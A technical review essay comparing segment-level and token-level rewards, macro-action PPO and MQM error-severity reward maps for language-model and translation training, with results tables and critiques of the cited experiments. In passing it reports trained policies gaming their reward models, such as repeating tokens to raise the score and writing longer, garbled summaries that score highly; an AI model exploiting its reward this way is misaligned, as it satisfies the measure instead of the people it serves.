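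With the other two starting models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards on every score except Llama's uncorrected win rate, where they nearly tied. On Llama, segment rewards gained 3.9 points over whole-response rewards on length-corrected AlpacaEval and 11.7 on Arena-Hard, while token rewards gained 2.6 and 7.3. Most of the improvement on these two scores therefore came with the move to token rewards, and going from tokens to segments added less. The results may differ for Phi-3-mini because it had already been through preference training and the other two had not, but three models are too few to tell.

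The two benchmarks also give different estimates of how much segment rewards improve on token rewards for Llama. On AlpacaEval, the segment policy leads by 7.7 points, but its answers are 30% longer, and correcting for length reduces the lead to 1.3 points. On Arena-Hard, it leads by 4.4 points with answers of almost equal length, so verbosity cannot explain the difference. However, this lead is only about one and a half times the sampling error.

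Yin and colleagues did not train sentence-level policies from the other two models, and their Phi-3-mini result is hard to interpret because they do not specify how they divided a sentence's reward among its tokens. The sentence-level policy's AlpacaEval results (25.56%, with 2,626 characters) are close to those of the segment policy that received each reward on the last token (25.98%, with 2,666 characters). If the sentence-level policy was rewarded the same way, its weakness may come mostly from where the reward was placed rather than from the use of sentences as segments.

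### Length

Yin and colleagues also conclude that segment rewards improve answers without making them much longer. This is true of Phi-3-mini, where the segment policy's answers are 4% longer than the whole-response policy's on AlpacaEval and 5% shorter on Arena-Hard. But the Phi-3.1-mini segment policy writes 16% more on AlpacaEval, and the Llama one writes 20% more on Arena-Hard, where scores are not corrected for length. The 11.7-point gain on Arena-Hard may therefore be partly due to length, so the length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval are better evidence of higher quality.

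The paper reports no comparisons by human judges, and correcting for length cannot remove other biases the AI judges may have, such as those toward lists or a confident tone.

### Side effects on other abilities

Preference training can damage abilities it does not reward, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Yin and colleagues checked for this by running the Phi-3-mini policies on six tests from a public leaderboard. ARC covers school science, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Winograd tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text, MMLU covers exam subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The last column is the average of the first five.

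| Rewards in PPO | ARC | TruthfulQA | Winograd | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.76 | 54.44 | 74.51 | 79.03 | 70.41 | 81.6 | 70.79 | 68.63 |
| Whole response | 64.76 | 55.11 | 74.35 | 79.32 | 70.42 | 77.8 | 70.29 | 68.79 |
| Sentence | 63.40 | 53.99 | 72.93 | 79.34 | 70.42 | 84.1 | 70.70 | 68.02 |
| Token | 62.71 | 53.94 | 71.43 | 79.46 | 70.55 | 87.3 | 70.90 | 67.62 |
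| Segment | 62.71 | 54.74 | 72.06 | 79.23 | 70.42 | 86.7 | 70.98 | 67.83 |

The averages are all close to 71, which Yin and colleagues take as evidence that their method avoids the alignment tax. But the segment policy's average stayed near 71 only because a 5-point gain on GSM8K offset losses of about 2 points each on ARC and Winograd. A loss of that size on one test could be chance. But all three policies with denser rewards lost points on both tests, while the whole-response policy did not, so a small alignment tax is plausible.

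The difference is more striking in mathematics, where the segment policy beats the whole-response policy by 8.9 points on GSM8K, about six times the sampling error. The policy that received the average of its segment scores as a single final reward also fell below the starting model, to 78.6. The drop therefore seems to come from giving PPO one reward per response, not from the kind of reward model. GSM8K is the only one of the six tests in which the policy writes out its answer, so the gain could reflect clearer written working as well as better reasoning.

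None of these tests measures whether long answers are accurate or follow every instruction. Yin and colleagues also present four sample answers from the segment policy as evidence against an alignment tax, but two have visible faults. When asked to introduce Frederic Mishkin's *Financial Markets and Institutions*, the policy describes a different Mishkin textbook. When asked for a quick breakfast with at least 30 grams of protein, it gives a recipe that takes 20 to 25 minutes to bake and doesn't state the amount of protein or number of servings.

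### Was the whole-response baseline strong enough?

Yin and colleagues write that they followed standard recipes for the baselines and tuned them enough for a fair comparison, but they do not describe this tuning. For the segment method, they report testing four cutoffs, four normalizers and three ways of placing the reward. They document only one difference in PPO settings, and it is small. The limit on changes to the value model's predictions is 0.25 for segment and token rewards and 0.2 for whole-response rewards.

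Two other settings may matter more. The first is $\lambda$. Wu and colleagues' whole-response reward worked best with a higher $\lambda$ than their denser rewards did. Yin and colleagues' hyperparameter tables do not list $\lambda$, and nothing in their paper suggests that they tuned it separately for the whole-response policy.

The same KL coefficient, 0.01, also has a different effect in the two methods. A 600-token answer has about 60 segments, each with a normalized reward whose standard deviation is roughly 1. The sum of these rewards has a standard deviation of almost 8 if they vary independently, and more if they tend to rise and fall together. A normalized whole-response reward has a standard deviation of about 1, so the KL penalty is roughly eight times weaker relative to the reward in segment training. This lets the policy move further from its starting point.

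Yin and colleagues do not report how far each policy moved. In the *S2T-RLHF* experiments, policies with denser rewards moved further, and the ranking by distance matched the ranking by final reward. A whole-response run with a KL coefficient near 0.001 would show how much of the gap comes from the weaker penalty. It might well narrow the gap, but it could also lead the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

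The whole-response baseline also lacks even splitting, since its reward arrives on the last token. A natural control would spread that reward evenly over the whole answer. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* includes this comparison for training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant dialogues, with five random seeds. The average reward was 6.93 with the reward at the end, 6.17 with the reward spread evenly, and 7.31 with SCAR, the paper's own method, which divides the reward according to each part's estimated contribution. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, however, spreading the reward evenly did better than placing it at the end, so even splitting alone does not reliably improve results.

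### Evidence from other experiments

Yin and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but no one seems to have independently rerun the comparison or used the method as a baseline in a later paper. Nikulkov, for example, cites the paper as related work but compares his reward models with other methods. The best available evidence therefore comes from experiments with similar methods.

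In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with several 70-billion-parameter reward models, including their own token-level model, Q-RM, and the version of Yang and colleagues' token-level model that averages token scores. They used both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a value model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where the policy scored 22.40% before reinforcement learning.

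| Reward model | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 24.33% | 26.53% |
| Averaged token scores | 26.46% | 25.44% |
| Q-RM token scores | 26.05% | 27.07% |

With PPO, both token-level models beat the whole-response model by about two points. With REINFORCE, the whole-response model did better than it had with PPO, and better than the averaged token scores. The PPO settings probably explain much of this. Chen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, which shrinks a reward 100 tokens away to less than 0.003% of its value, so the start of a long answer got almost no signal from a final reward. The differences are also small. The uncorrected win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points. The errors reported for most of the corrected rates are much smaller, around 0.1 points, and look too low for 805 prompts.

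*S2T-RLHF* tests its sentence-then-token method with Gemma-2-9B as the policy. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat the ordinary whole-response reward by 53.0% to 36.5%, with the rest ties. It beat a sentence-only version by more, 54.5% to 35.4%, which suggests that sentence rewards alone brought no improvement. With a reward model as the judge, the full method won by 51.1% to 39.5% against the whole-response reward but only 49.5% to 44.6% against the sentence-only version, which suggests that sentence rewards alone did help. Sentence rewards made early training more stable than token rewards did under aggressive settings, but their effect on answer quality is unclear.

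Dense rewards can also require more computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) covers 1,668 training runs on reasoning tasks, some with a reward that scores each step by generating continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reward beat standard GRPO after equal numbers of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and with equal training time the model finished 7.8 points behind standard GRPO. Yin and colleagues' method avoids this extra computation because it generates no continuations and the reward model can score every segment in one pass.

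Later results with whole-response rewards are well above the scores from 2025. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about the size of Phi-3-mini, on UltraFeedback prompts. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 59.39% to 77.05% with GRPO and to 80.90% with DPPO, the paper's own algorithm, while its answers became more than a third shorter. The starting models and reward models differ too much for a direct comparison with Yin and colleagues' 12-point gain on Phi-3-mini, but these results show that a whole-response reward can produce large gains on this benchmark.

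Those scores come from training step 150, because later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval although their learned reward kept rising. Yin and colleagues compare policies after a fixed number of passes through the prompts, two for the Phi models and one for Llama. If one kind of reward leads to overoptimization sooner than another, the ranking could depend on when training stops.

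## Does it help to compute the policy update per segment as well?

Scoring text in segments and updating the policy in segments are separate choices. Segment rewards determine where feedback arrives. With segment actions, the algorithm treats a run of tokens as a single decision, with one value prediction, one advantage and sometimes one probability ratio. Papers often merge the two ideas. Yin and colleagues define each segment as an action, but their experiments test only segment rewards, because they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and use a standard PPO program, which computes a value, an advantage and a ratio for every token.

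In *MA-RLHF*, Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024) at Baidu kept an ordinary reward model that scores whole responses and changed only the policy's actions, from tokens to segments. Comparing their method with standard PPO therefore isolates the effect of segment actions.

### How macro actions work

A macro action is a group of basic actions that a learner treats as one, an old idea in planning and reinforcement learning. In MA-RLHF it is a run of consecutive tokens. The policy still writes one token at a time, and the training program groups the tokens afterwards, so the finished model costs no more to run. Chai and colleagues tried several rules for ending a macro action:

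- The simplest rule ends it after a fixed number of tokens, usually five. A variant uses lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 in random order.
- The parsing rule breaks the response into a tree of phrases and turns each phrase of fewer than five tokens into an action. Single tokens, such as punctuation marks, join the previous action.
- The perplexity rule starts a new action at each token that raises the perplexity of the response so far. Like an entropy cutoff, it cuts where the text is hard to predict.

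A fixed length of five splits the *Middlemarch* answer into "Happy to help George Eliot / wrote that novel published in / eight parts", regardless of meaning.

The program then computes the advantages in four steps:

1. Add up the token rewards within each macro action. Only the last action contains the reward model's score, and the others contain just KL penalties.
2. Average the value model's predictions over the action's tokens.
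3. Apply generalized advantage estimation, counting each macro action as one step.
4. Give every token in the action the same advantage.

In the paper's formula, PPO also clips one ratio per macro action, based on the joint probability of its tokens. That ratio is the product of the token ratios, so small changes compound. If five tokens each become 4% more likely, the product reaches 1.22, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2 even though each token's ratio is only 1.04. But the code in the paper's appendix clips each token's ratio separately and shares only the advantage across the macro action. If the experiments used this code, they tested shared advantages but did not test segment-level ratios.

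### From 200 decisions to 40

Suppose a response has 200 tokens and gets one reward at the end. Macro actions of five tokens reduce the number of decisions from 200 to 40. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, which Chai and colleagues used for both methods, this greatly increases the direct weight of the final reward in the first token's advantage.

| Tokens per action | Decisions | Direct weight of the final reward at the first token |
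|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard PPO) | 200 | $0.95^{199} \approx 0.00004$ |
| 5 | 40 | $0.95^{39} \approx 0.14$ |
| 10 | 20 | $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$ |
| 200 | 1 | 1 |

Standard PPO can get the same weight more simply by raising $\lambda$ to 0.99, because a decay of 0.99 every token is about the same as a decay of 0.95 every five tokens. The weight is then $0.99^{199} \approx 0.14$. A PPO run with this higher $\lambda$ would therefore be the obvious control, but Chai and colleagues list only 0.95.

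Averaging the value predictions can also shift credit from an action to the one before it. A value model normally predicts just before each token, so in a five-token action, four of the five predictions already reflect the first token. Take "George Eliot wrote that novel" as one action, and suppose that choosing "George" raises the expected final reward by 0.5. With accurate predictions, the action's average value rises by 0.4, and the algorithm subtracts this average when it computes the advantage. The action therefore gets credit of only 0.1, while the greeting before it gets $0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.1 \approx 0.50$, although the greeting did not contribute to the increase.

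Using the prediction from the start of the action would avoid this, but Chai and colleagues don't report trying it. They compared the plain average, an average weighted by position, and the last token's prediction. The plain average gave the highest reward-model scores, while the last token's prediction gave the best consistency and fluency according to GPT-4.

### Results in summarization, dialogue, question answering and code

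The main experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), responding in dialogues (HH-RLHF) and answering questions (WebGPT Comparisons). The baseline was standard PPO with the same reward model. GPT-4o and human annotators compared responses to 50 prompts per task.

| Task | Parameters | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, macro actions | GPT-4o preferred macro actions | People preferred macro actions |
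|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 2 billion | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries | 7 billion | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue | 2 billion | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| Dialogue | 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

Macro actions clearly helped with summaries. On dialogue, people preferred the responses trained with macro actions in 52% and 56% of comparisons on 50 prompts, which doesn't establish a difference unless many of the other comparisons were ties. In question answering, macro actions raised the reward score only from −0.62 to −0.60 for the smaller model and from −0.61 to −0.56 for the larger one, although GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answers with macro actions 64% of the time. The team stopped training early on this task because the policy had begun to raise its reward by repeating tokens.

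The paper also gives the gains as percentages, such as 68% for the smaller summarization model. These percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. A difference of 0.57 between two responses' scores corresponds to a 64% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one, and a difference of 0.02 corresponds to a 50.5% chance.

Training was also faster. The smaller summarization model needed about 1,700 updates to reach the score that PPO reached after 3,700. The advantage extended beyond Gemma to Llama-3.2-3B, where the summarization score rose from 3.33 to 3.96. GPT-4o preferred the macro-action summaries 61% of the time and the PPO ones 34%.

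Training the 7-billion-parameter summarization model with macro actions was unstable at a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the team lowered it to 0.01. It is unclear whether the PPO baseline also used 0.01. If it did not, part of the largest win rate, 86%, may come from the weaker KL penalty.

Code generation gives cleaner evidence because the reward came from compiling and testing the program, not from a learned reward model that could be exploited. The task was APPS, a set of programming problems whose reference solutions average about 200 tokens, and the models were versions of CodeGemma. With ten-token actions, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 6.98% to 9.48% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.92% to 5.45% for the 2-billion-parameter model. The smaller gain could be due to chance, even with 5,000 test problems.

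### How long should an action be?

Chai and colleagues tested actions of 3, 5 and 10 tokens and actions covering the whole response. All scored higher than standard PPO. For summaries, the reward model gave whole-response actions the highest score, while GPT-4o rated 5-token actions highest. For dialogue, 10-token actions got the highest reward score.

An example in the paper suggests why the two judges disagreed about summaries. A Reddit user asks for help with an overweight cat. The PPO summary has 35 words and the one from five-token actions has 63. The one from whole-response actions is a 74-word run-on sentence that says the other cat has both the same weight and a normal weight. So the policy with the highest reward score may simply have exploited the reward model more. If the longer summaries are typical, length may also explain part of the win rates, which are not corrected for length.

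Whole-response actions give the final reward its full weight, so their high reward scores fit the idea that macro actions work mainly by reducing decay. RLOO's result fits this idea less well. RLOO also treats the response as one action, but it has no value model and compares four responses to each prompt. It scored 0.81 on summaries, about the same as standard PPO, so either removing the decay is not enough or RLOO needed better settings.

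Where the cuts fall seems to matter little. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred the results to those of standard PPO 78% of the time with either fixed-length or parsed actions, and 72% with the perplexity rule. Parsing was slightly ahead on dialogue (62% against 58%) and on code (5.56% of problems solved against 5.45%), but these differences are too small to show that it is better. A segment-level reward model needs complete phrases, but a macro action only shares an advantage among neighboring tokens, which works reasonably well even when the cut splits a phrase.

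### Would a higher λ do the same job?

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* comes closer to answering this. It keeps a value prediction and a ratio for every token, but applies the decay $\lambda$ only at segment boundaries. After training Qwen3-8B-base on mathematics, it averaged 40.98% on four competition tests. PPO averaged 38.76% with $\lambda = 1$ and 38.89% with a $\lambda$ that rose with response length. Using segments therefore scored about two points higher on average than using a higher $\lambda$, although the length-dependent $\lambda$ did slightly better on one of the four tests.

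The paper's theory doesn't explain this gain. It shows that longer segments lower an upper bound on the bias from value errors, assuming segments of equal length and errors that grow with distance from the end. But a higher $\lambda$ lowers the same bound, and five-token segments with $\lambda = 0.95$ give nearly the same bound as single tokens with $\lambda = 0.99$. If the two-point gain is real, it more likely comes from placing the boundaries at improbable tokens than from having fewer steps.

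### Estimating segment advantages by sampling

*Segment Policy Optimization* scores a segment without a reward model or a value model. It generates nine continuations from the start of the segment and nine from the end, and the advantage is the difference between the two sets in how often they reach the correct answer. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 56.7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. However, the method also updates only tokens that the policy gave a probability below 90%. Adding that restriction to GRPO raised its accuracy to 53.6%, so only about three points of the eleven-point gain depend on the segment advantages.

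### Sharing the probability ratio

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* computes one value, one advantage and one policy ratio for each segment. The ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so if five tokens each become 4% more likely, the segment's ratio is 1.04, whereas multiplying the token ratios would give 1.22. This prevents long segments from reaching the clipping limit merely because they are long.

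The paper compares this ratio with ordinary token ratios on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solves problems with images, keeping the rest of the method the same.

| Probability ratio | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 47.92% | 44.07% | 43.91% |
| Per segment | 52.75% | 47.30% | 45.81% |

This is the most direct evidence that the ratio matters. The paper calls its segments "reasoning steps", but they average only about three tokens because the method cuts at the most uncertain 30% of tokens.

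*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) also uses a geometric mean per segment, but with one reward for the whole response and no value model. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, its 1.7-billion-parameter model got 20 of 240 sampled answers right, versus 11 for GRPO and 14 for a method with one ratio for the whole response. The per-segment ratio may not be the cause of the improvement, because HISPO also gives uncertain segments more weight and its responses became much longer during training.

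Any benefit may come from clipping all of a segment's tokens together rather than from multiplying their advantages by a shared ratio. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the whole-response ratio, found that its method clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still trained more efficiently. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from the update but kept the whole-response clipping, and the learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped. The paper describes this test as preliminary, and it covers whole responses, not segments.

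### Combining segment rewards with segment actions

Segment-level rewards and segment-level policy updates are easy to combine, because generalized advantage estimation can treat each segment as one step and use its reward. The formulas in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* allow a reward for every segment, but the method sets all of them except the last to zero.

Combining them would also remove the need to divide a segment's reward among its tokens. In the *Middlemarch* answer, the normalized rewards are about −0.1, 1.0 and −0.2. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per segment, they contribute $1.0 - 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.81$ to every token of "George Eliot wrote that novel". With token actions and evenly split rewards, "George" gets 0.76 and "novel" only 0.02. If the policy writes "five parts" and this lowers the last reward by 0.8, "five" gets the full −0.8, compared with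 −0.39 under even splitting. "Published" also gets −0.8, but that penalty averages out over many responses.

Outside chat, *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trains agents with a reward for each interaction step. It gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage but still computes a ratio for each token. In robotics, *PAC-ACT* (2026) collects a reward at every time step but computes advantages and ratios for whole groups of movements. No one seems to have combined a learned segment-level reward model with per-segment policy updates for chat. *Segment Policy Optimization* describes how to add step rewards to its method but leaves RLHF to future work.

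The gains from segment rewards and macro actions may overlap. Macro actions help most when the only reward is hundreds of tokens away, but Yin and colleagues' segment rewards arrive about every ten tokens. One useful experiment would be to train four policies, one for each combination of reward (whole-response or segment) and action (token or segment), with $\lambda$ tuned separately for each.

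## How do translation errors and their severity become rewards?

Machine translation is a natural place to try rewards based on marked errors, because professional translators already grade systems by highlighting mistakes and rating their severity. Evaluator models can predict these marks for new translations. A severity map then turns the marks into rewards by assigning each word a number based on whether it is correct or part of a minor, major or critical error. The choice of numbers can determine whether training helps. In the main experiment on this question, the weights translators normally use brought no improvement, but a different set did.

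### Learning from marked words

Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether a system could learn from users who highlight the correct part of a translation. Their training objective gives each word $\tilde e_i$ of the system's own translation a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the user marked the word as correct and 0 otherwise:

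$$\sum_i w_i \log p(\tilde e_i \mid \tilde e_{<i}, f)$$

Here $f$ is the source sentence. The system learns to repeat the marked words and ignores the rest. No dataset of such marks existed, so the team simulated them by marking the longest run of words that each machine translation shared with a human translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how much a translation's short word sequences overlap with those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

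| Training | German to English | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| On its own translations, without feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| With the best sentence-level feedback | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| With marked chunks | 32.3 | 38.8 |

Marked chunks beat sentence-level feedback by 0.7 points in one language pair and 2.6 in the other. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unmarked made almost no difference. Wrong marks did more harm, and when half of the marked words were incorrect, the Spanish score fell to 35.6, the same as without feedback. The simulation is a best case because its marks come from the human translations that real feedback is supposed to replace.

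In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten annotators, most of them translation students, work on German translations of TED talks. The annotators marked the wrong words in some sentences and corrected others. A correction took about five times as long as a marking and needed 0.6 clicks or keystrokes per character, compared with 0.03 for a marking. When correcting, annotators also changed text that they would probably have accepted when marking. They left 26% of sentences unmarked in the marking task but only 0.3% unchanged in the correction task.

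The team then fine-tuned a translation model on roughly 1,000 sentences of each kind. Corrections and markings each raised its BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6. The markings achieved this only when wrong words were penalized, with a weight of −0.5 for those words and 0.5 for the rest. Weights of 0 and 1 gave 24.4. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much work as all the markings, gave only 24.1.

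However, the location of the marks made little difference. When Kreutzer and colleagues gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked wrong, the model still reached 24.5. One likely reason is that the marks were noisy. Annotators disagreed even about how much of a sentence was wrong, with agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.54 for corrections.

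### How translators grade errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects, labels each marked error with a category and a severity. A mark without these labels doesn't distinguish a clumsy phrase from a reversed meaning. Translation researchers now commonly use the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). In this version, translators read each passage in the context of its document and highlight up to five errors. They rate an error as major if it may mislead or confuse the reader, and as minor if it is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning.

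| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Minor, any other kind | 1 |
| Major | 5 |
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

A passage's score is the sum of these weights, averaged over the translators, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst. A punctuation error can also be major if it changes the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma."

The original MQM guidelines suggested weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected translators to disagree about it. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. Because they chose the weights for ranking finished systems, the same weights may not suit training. They also ignored the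 length of the marked span, so a major error has a weight of 5 whether it covers one word or ten.

### Evaluator models that predict the marks

In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained two evaluators, with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters. Each reads the translation together with the source sentence, a human translation, or both, and labels each token of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. It then joins neighboring faulty tokens into a span and gives the span the most severe of their labels.

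xCOMET learned first from about a million translations with a single quality score each, and then from 176,000 with MQM marks. Critical errors are rare in such data, so the team added artificial ones, for instance by replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence or repeating a phrase up to ten times.

*The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoMQM, which instead prompts a general language model to list the errors in a translation with their severity and category. The prompt has to include a few marked examples, because without them the models' answers were uninformative or hard to parse. With Google's PaLM-2 models, AutoMQM found more than half of the words in major errors, but it marked too much text. The larger model's error spans averaged about five words, compared with two for spans marked by humans.

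Neither method closely reproduces the error spans that humans mark. On news translations in three language pairs, the two xCOMET models had average F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.28, and GPT-4 with AutoMQM-style prompts had 0.26. These scores are less alarming because human annotators seldom agree on span boundaries. xCOMET does much better on blatant errors. When Guerreiro and colleagues altered good English translations of Chinese text, for example by changing a number or a name, the smaller model found at least one error in about 95% or more of the translations for each type of change.

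Severity judgments are another source of noise. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that detecting an error and judging its severity are partly independent abilities in both trained experts and language models. In an example from *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026), a human marked two short phrases as minor style errors, while an untrained evaluator marked most of the sentence as one major error. Further training without human marks corrected this.

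### From spans to token rewards

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, turn the output of the smaller xCOMET model into rewards in five steps:

1. The policy writes a complete translation.
2. xCOMET marks the error spans and their severities.
3. The severity map assigns a number to each level. Every word in a span gets the number for that span's severity, and every word outside a span gets the number for correct text.
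4. Each word passes its number on to all of its tokens.
5. REINFORCE or PPO updates the policy.

The fourth step is necessary because the policy and the evaluator may split words into tokens differently. Whole words give them a common unit.

REINFORCE with a single reward $R$ maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R(\hat y)\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)]$, where $x$ is the source sentence and $\hat y$ the translation. The token-level version gives each token its own reward $r_t$:

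$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})\Big]$$

As written, a token's reward affects only that token, so a word that leads to a mistake later in the sentence isn't penalized for it. PPO avoids this because its advantages include later rewards, here with a discount factor of 0.99. The token-level version of PPO uses the standard clipped objective, with one probability ratio and one advantage per token. The paper's formula for sentence-level PPO has one ratio for the whole translation, so if the code follows the formulas, the two versions differ in more than their rewards.

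Giving every token the full value is the repetition rule that did poorly in Yin and colleagues' chat experiments, and it makes an error's total penalty depend on its length as well as its MQM weight. A major error that spans ten words gets a total penalty of 50, twice that of a critical error in a single word. An evaluator that marks five words where a human would mark two therefore multiplies the penalty by 2.5. Rare words also gain weight, since the value of a word split into four tokens is counted four times.

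Repetition also penalizes tokens that did nothing wrong. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, give the example of a translation that says "a blessing in disguise" where the source means "a blessing in adversity". If the tokenizer splits the wrong word into "dis" and "guise", the mistake is "dis", because "guise" is the sensible way to continue. Their method trains directly on human MQM marks, without reinforcement learning, and lowers the probability of the span as a whole:

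$$L = -|w| \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t\Big)$$

where $w$ is the severity weight and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$. Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.2 and "guise", once "dis" is there, 0.99. Leaving out the weight, the loss pushes down the model's raw score for "dis" with a strength of about 0.2 and its score for "guise" with only 0.002. Applying the same kind of loss to each token separately would push "guise" down with a strength of 0.99, five times as hard as "dis".

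Policy gradients are closer to the first case. The gradient on a sampled token's raw score is its reward times $1 - p_t$, so a reward of −5 gives −4.0 for "dis" and −0.05 for "guise". Copying a word's reward to all of its tokens is therefore less harmful than it looks, at least when the later tokens are nearly certain.

### What each severity map rewards

Ramos and colleagues compared five maps from error severity to reward. The MQM map uses the usual penalties of 1 and 5, and a penalty of 25 for critical errors, whereas xCOMET's own sentence score counts a critical error as 10. The reversed maps take another map's numbers, drop or change their signs, and assign them in the opposite order.

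| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |

All five maps give a correct word a higher reward than a faulty one, but they treat length differently. For example, the policy might translate a French sentence about a doctor who has prescribed a new drug for back pain as "The doctor has prescribed a new drug for high fever." The last two of the ten words are a major error. Under the MQM map, the eight correct words get 0 and the two wrong ones get −5 each, for a total of −10. Under the custom map, each correct word gets 8 and each wrong one gets 2, for a total of $8 \times 8 + 2 \times 2 = 68$. The table compares this translation with two correct ones, "The doctor has prescribed a new drug for back pain" and "The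 doctor prescribed a new drug for backache". It counts each word as one token and ignores the discount.

| Map | Wrong, 10 words | Correct, 10 words | Correct, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| MQM | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed MQM | 202 | 250 | 200 |
| Custom | 68 | 80 | 64 |
| Reversed custom | −16 | −10 | −8 |

The custom map gives 2 points to a word in a major error, but the policy can still learn to avoid the error because a policy gradient depends on how a word's reward compares with the alternatives. Suppose the policy picks the right word 70% of the time, for 8 points, and otherwise makes a major error, for 2. REINFORCE without a baseline reinforces whichever word it samples, with a strength equal to the reward times one minus the word's probability. On average, the right word gains $0.7 \times 8 \times 0.3 = 1.68$ and the wrong one gains $0.3 \times 2 \times 0.7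 = 0.42$, so the net update favors the right word by 1.26.

A value model that predicts the average reward of 6.2 turns the two rewards into advantages of +1.8 and −4.2. Subtracting this baseline reduces noise and leaves the average net push at 1.26, but sampling an error now always lowers its probability. An all-positive map can therefore discourage errors about as well as a negative one, provided the number of words stays the same.

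As with summed segment scores, adding a constant to every reward matters when the number of words can change. In the table, the custom map gives the wrong ten-word translation 68 points and the correct eight-word one 64. Reversed MQM also scores the wrong translation higher, but by a smaller margin. Under the custom map, even a superfluous word that xCOMET marks as a critical error adds a point, and no baseline corrects this bias toward longer translations. The reversed custom map has the opposite bias because every additional word subtracts at least a point.

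Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's clipping reduces length bias by preventing longer sequences from accumulating disproportionately high rewards. But clipping only limits the size of each update, so it can slow a drift toward longer translations but doesn't remove the incentive to produce them. The KL penalty also restrains the policy, and translation leaves less room for padding than chat because the source sentence determines the content.

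### Which map worked?

To compare the maps, the team trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, to translate TED talks from English to French. COMET22 is a learned metric that was not part of the reward. The second column shows how many fewer points each map gives a word in a minor error than a correct word.

| Map | Cost of a minor error | COMET22 | xCOMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
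| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 86.01 | 91.07 | 45.63 |
| MQM | 1 | 85.97 | 91.01 | 45.68 |
| Reversed custom | 1 | 85.90 | 91.33 | 45.89 |
| Binary | 2 | 85.87 | 90.90 | 45.44 |
| Custom | 4 | 87.17 | 92.17 | 46.58 |
| Reversed MQM | 20 | 82.20 | 84.58 | 41.47 |

Only the custom map clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. The standard MQM weights barely changed the COMET22 score and did not raise the xCOMET score, even though xCOMET marked the errors used to compute the rewards. This suggests that the policy hardly learned from those rewards, rather than learning to exploit flaws in xCOMET.

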